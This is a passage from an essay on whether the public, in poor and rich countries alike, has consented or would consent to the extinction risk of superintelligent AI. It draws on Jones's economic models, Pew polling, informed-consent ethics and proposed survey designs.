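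Longer life may be an even better argument. Jones notes that a gain in life expectancy is in the same units as a risk of death, so it doesn't lose its value as people get richer. In his simplest example, with nothing discounted, people should accept any one-off risk of extinction below

1 − (life expectancy now) / (life expectancy with AI)

Life expectancy is about 54 years in Nigeria and 79 in the United States. If AI raised both to Japan's 85 years, the maximum acceptable risk under the formula would be 36% for Nigerians and 7% for Americans.

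The case for accepting extinction risk on behalf of the poor seems to come mainly from economists like Jones, who works at Stanford. Leaders of poorer countries have made a similar argument about other dangers. Indira Gandhi, then India's prime minister, asked the 1972 United Nations environment conference whether poverty and need were not the greatest polluters, and warned rich countries against holding back the development of poor ones. Someone who admires that speech should also take seriously the hopes people in Lagos have for AI.

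The numbers, however, depend heavily on how sharply the utility function curves, which nobody can check. With a more sharply curved function, which Jones also considers, extra money loses its value faster and *v*(*c*) becomes 7*c* − 1. The average American still has a *v* of 6, but the person who lives on $4,000 has a *v* of −0.3, which would mean that her life is worse than death and that any gamble is worth taking. Hundreds of millions of people who live on less would disagree. The model is calibrated to American lives and can be badly wrong about other people's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that all such models assume that the curve describing how one person spreads her consumption over time also governs how much risk of extinction humanity should accept.

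The relevant *g* is growth in the shopkeeper's own income. If the world economy grows at 10% but her income rises by only 3%, then even at a 1% yearly risk her gain falls short of her expected loss of 3.7%, and she should refuse. Only growth beyond what she would get without superintelligence counts as a gain. Poor countries can grow fast by adopting existing technology, as South Korea did, and most of the gap between 54 and 85 years comes from differences in clean water, vaccines, safer births and ordinary hospitals. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, but they also have more ways to get it without superintelligence.

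Another limit Jones mentions is that his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, since each person's danger is the same in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is worse. The difference may matter especially in poor families, where parents often take risks so that their children won't have to. A father who crosses the desert to find work risks his life for his daughter's schooling, but the AI gamble risks her life too.

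The same reasoning can also support ugly conclusions. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person at American values. Under log utility, avoiding the same risk is worth about $6,000 to the person on $4,000. Her figure is lower because she has less money, not because her life matters less. In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo arguing by similar logic that rich countries should send their pollution to poor ones. It caused an outcry, and he later said it was meant to be sarcastic. People who would reject that trade should be wary of citing how little poor people would pay to avoid danger as a reason to expose them to more of it.

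If well-informed Nigerians accepted a larger risk than well-informed Swedes, we should still respect their choice, because we would have no grounds for calling them irrational. But Jones's model only describes what people might reasonably choose, and isn't evidence that anyone in Kano has made that choice.

### Hope in Lagos and fear in Ohio

If critics set aside hopeful answers from Nigeria because the respondents know little about the danger, defenders of the companies can reply that fearful answers from uninformed Americans should be set aside too. Most Americans have heard of AI, but few have weighed the arguments about superintelligence. A woman in Ohio who tells Pew that she is more concerned than excited may be thinking of her job, or of a film she saw.

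The demand for a single standard is fair, but applying one is harder than it looks. Suppose that we counted only people who had heard "a lot" about AI, in every country alike. In Pew's 2025 survey that was 47% of Americans, 18% of Indonesians, 17% of Nigerians and 14% of Indians. Counting all adults, Americans make up 17% of the four countries taken together. Counting only those who had heard a lot, they make up

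127 / (127 + 144 + 36 + 20) = 39%

where the figures are millions of people. The same rule for everybody would more than double the influence of the richest country. And it would select for the wrong knowledge, since people can hear a lot about chatbots without hearing anything about extinction.

A better reply from critics is that an uninformed refusal can count where uninformed consent would not. *Informed Consent* gives the example of a patient who refuses a safe operation because of a simple misunderstanding. There is no time to correct him, and without the operation he will have a moderate disability. His refusal is uninformed, yet doctors may not operate on him by force. Had he agreed to a risky operation because of a similar misunderstanding, his consent would not have counted.

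Philosophers explain this asymmetry in several ways. One is that each of us has the final say over an area of life, starting with our own bodies, even if we choose foolishly. Another starts from the fact that other people may not cut me open unless I let them. My consent removes that protection, so it needs to be informed, while my refusal leaves the protection in place. The encyclopedia entry also cites philosophers who reject the asymmetry and would allow doctors to overrule a refusal that rests on a mistake.

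Even if we accept the asymmetry, it has limits. It belongs to a person's own area of life, and the entry allows an exception where refusal would put others in severe danger. The woman in Ohio is refusing something that other people want to do, and some of them hope it will cure them. A company that trains a model with a 10% chance of killing her is surely doing something to her. If the chance is one in a billion, she and the company are more like neighbours with different wishes, and her refusal looks more like an attempt to stop a phone mast because of a rumour. How much an uninformed "no" should count therefore depends partly on how large the danger is, which is what she is uninformed about.

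The asymmetry also protects only people who have refused something. Most people who tell Pew they are concerned about AI in daily life have not refused a risk of extinction, any more than the excited ones have accepted it. The asymmetry gives hopeful people no matching right to what they want. A patient who wants the next available kidney and fully understands the operation still has to wait his turn, because his wishes give him no claim on what belongs to others.

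This affects the two readings of the critics' third premise differently. The weak form, that most people have not agreed to the risk, does not depend on polls showing fear in Ohio, and polls showing uninformed hope in Lagos cannot refute it, because uninformed acceptance is not permission. A critic who holds the weak form can therefore disregard every poll in this dispute, including those that favour his side.

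The strong form of the claim, that most people would refuse the risk, is a prediction, and the rules of consent don't help with predictions. They determine whether a doctor may operate, not what the patient would have decided if he had understood. The symmetry objection is correct here. If an uninformed hopeful answer is poor evidence that someone would accept the risk, an uninformed worried answer is equally poor evidence that she would refuse it. Critics who discard the hopeful answers from Lagos, keep the worried ones from Ohio and then announce a majority are applying the standard to only one side.

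Discounting uninformed answers doesn't help the hopeful side either, because it leaves the reply based on world opinion with no more support than the strong form of the claim that reply was meant to refute.

### What people would say if they understood

Both sides can appeal to hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give if they were informed. Doctors rely on something like it when an unconscious patient needs surgery, presuming she would agree because most people would and nothing suggests she is different. *Informed Consent* notes that some ethicists find the phrase "presumed consent" misleading, since the patient has agreed to nothing. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

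Hypothetical consent can stand in for an unconscious patient's permission because nobody can ask her and almost everyone would want the operation. With AI, pollsters can ask people, and nobody knows what most would say, so hypothetical consent is a poor substitute for permission. It might still be worth estimating, because the strong form of the third premise is a claim about what people would consent to.

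One statistical method comes from the American political scientist Larry Bartels, who in 1996 estimated how Americans would have voted in six presidential elections had they all been well informed. He compared well-informed voters with badly informed ones of the same age, income, education and so on, and assumed that the second group would vote like the first if it learned more. Individual votes shifted by about ten percentage points on average. Most of the shifts cancelled out, but incumbents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Researchers could do the same for AI by comparing, for example, graduates in Lagos who know the arguments about catastrophe with graduates there who don't, and then making the same comparison among farmers.

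For now they would find few farmers in the first group. The method would also have to assume that people who seek out such arguments are otherwise like people who don't. A deliberative forum avoids this assumption by informing everyone in a random sample, but it is then unclear whether the few hundred participants can speak for everyone else. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people should be able to endorse the laws they live under, not merely defer to the judgement of others. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that full agreement is unattainable and that we reasonably rely on other people's judgement all the time. On his view, a forum in Lagos could give Nigerians a reason to accept or refuse the risk, but it could not accept or refuse it on their behalf.

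A harder problem is deciding what counts as informed, because the definition could determine which view has the majority. In Germany, people who had heard a lot about AI were much less likely to be mainly concerned about it than people who had heard less. If "informed" means familiar with AI, a statistical correction would lower the estimate of German concern. At the Harvard event, 50 minutes of Nate Soares's arguments raised the audience's average estimate of the danger, most of all among newcomers. If "informed" means having heard the case for catastrophe, the correction would raise the estimate of concern.

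Courts have faced a smaller version of this problem in deciding what a doctor should tell a patient. *Informed Consent* describes three standards. The professional standard requires whatever doctors customarily mention. Applied to AI, it would let developers decide what people are told, and American and English courts have largely abandoned it in medicine. The reasonable-person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would want to know. For AI, that must include the fact that some of the people building it expect a disaster, but the standard leaves open how much time to spend on their reasons. The individual standard requires whatever matters to each person, given her own values. It is the most respectful of the three, but it is the least useful to a pollster because respondents with different values would hear different briefings, so their answers would not be comparable.

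More information doesn't always help, because consent forms that list every serious risk can grow so long that patients understand less. Some experiences are impossible to grasp in advance, and life alongside superintelligent machines is probably one of them, so perhaps nobody could give fully informed consent to it. Some philosophers think consent can still be valid if the person knows how little she understands and prefers to go ahead anyway. That may be the most honest form of acceptance anyone can give. If a Nigerian said "nobody knows what this will do, it might kill us, and I would still rather have it than go on like this", her answer would deserve to count in full.

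A pollster who wanted to learn how many people would accept the risk once informed could use several briefings instead of looking for a single correct one. Developers would write one and their critics another, and each side would check the other's for factual errors. A third would be a text that both sides could accept. Each respondent would hear one briefing, chosen at random, in her own language, and then answer a few questions to test whether she had understood it. Suppose 55% accepted a 1% risk after the developers' version and 35% after the critics'. Then neither side could claim the informed majority, and the 20-point gap would measure how much the answer still depended on who wrote the briefing. If 35% accepted after one and 30% after the other, most people would have rejected the risk after either version.
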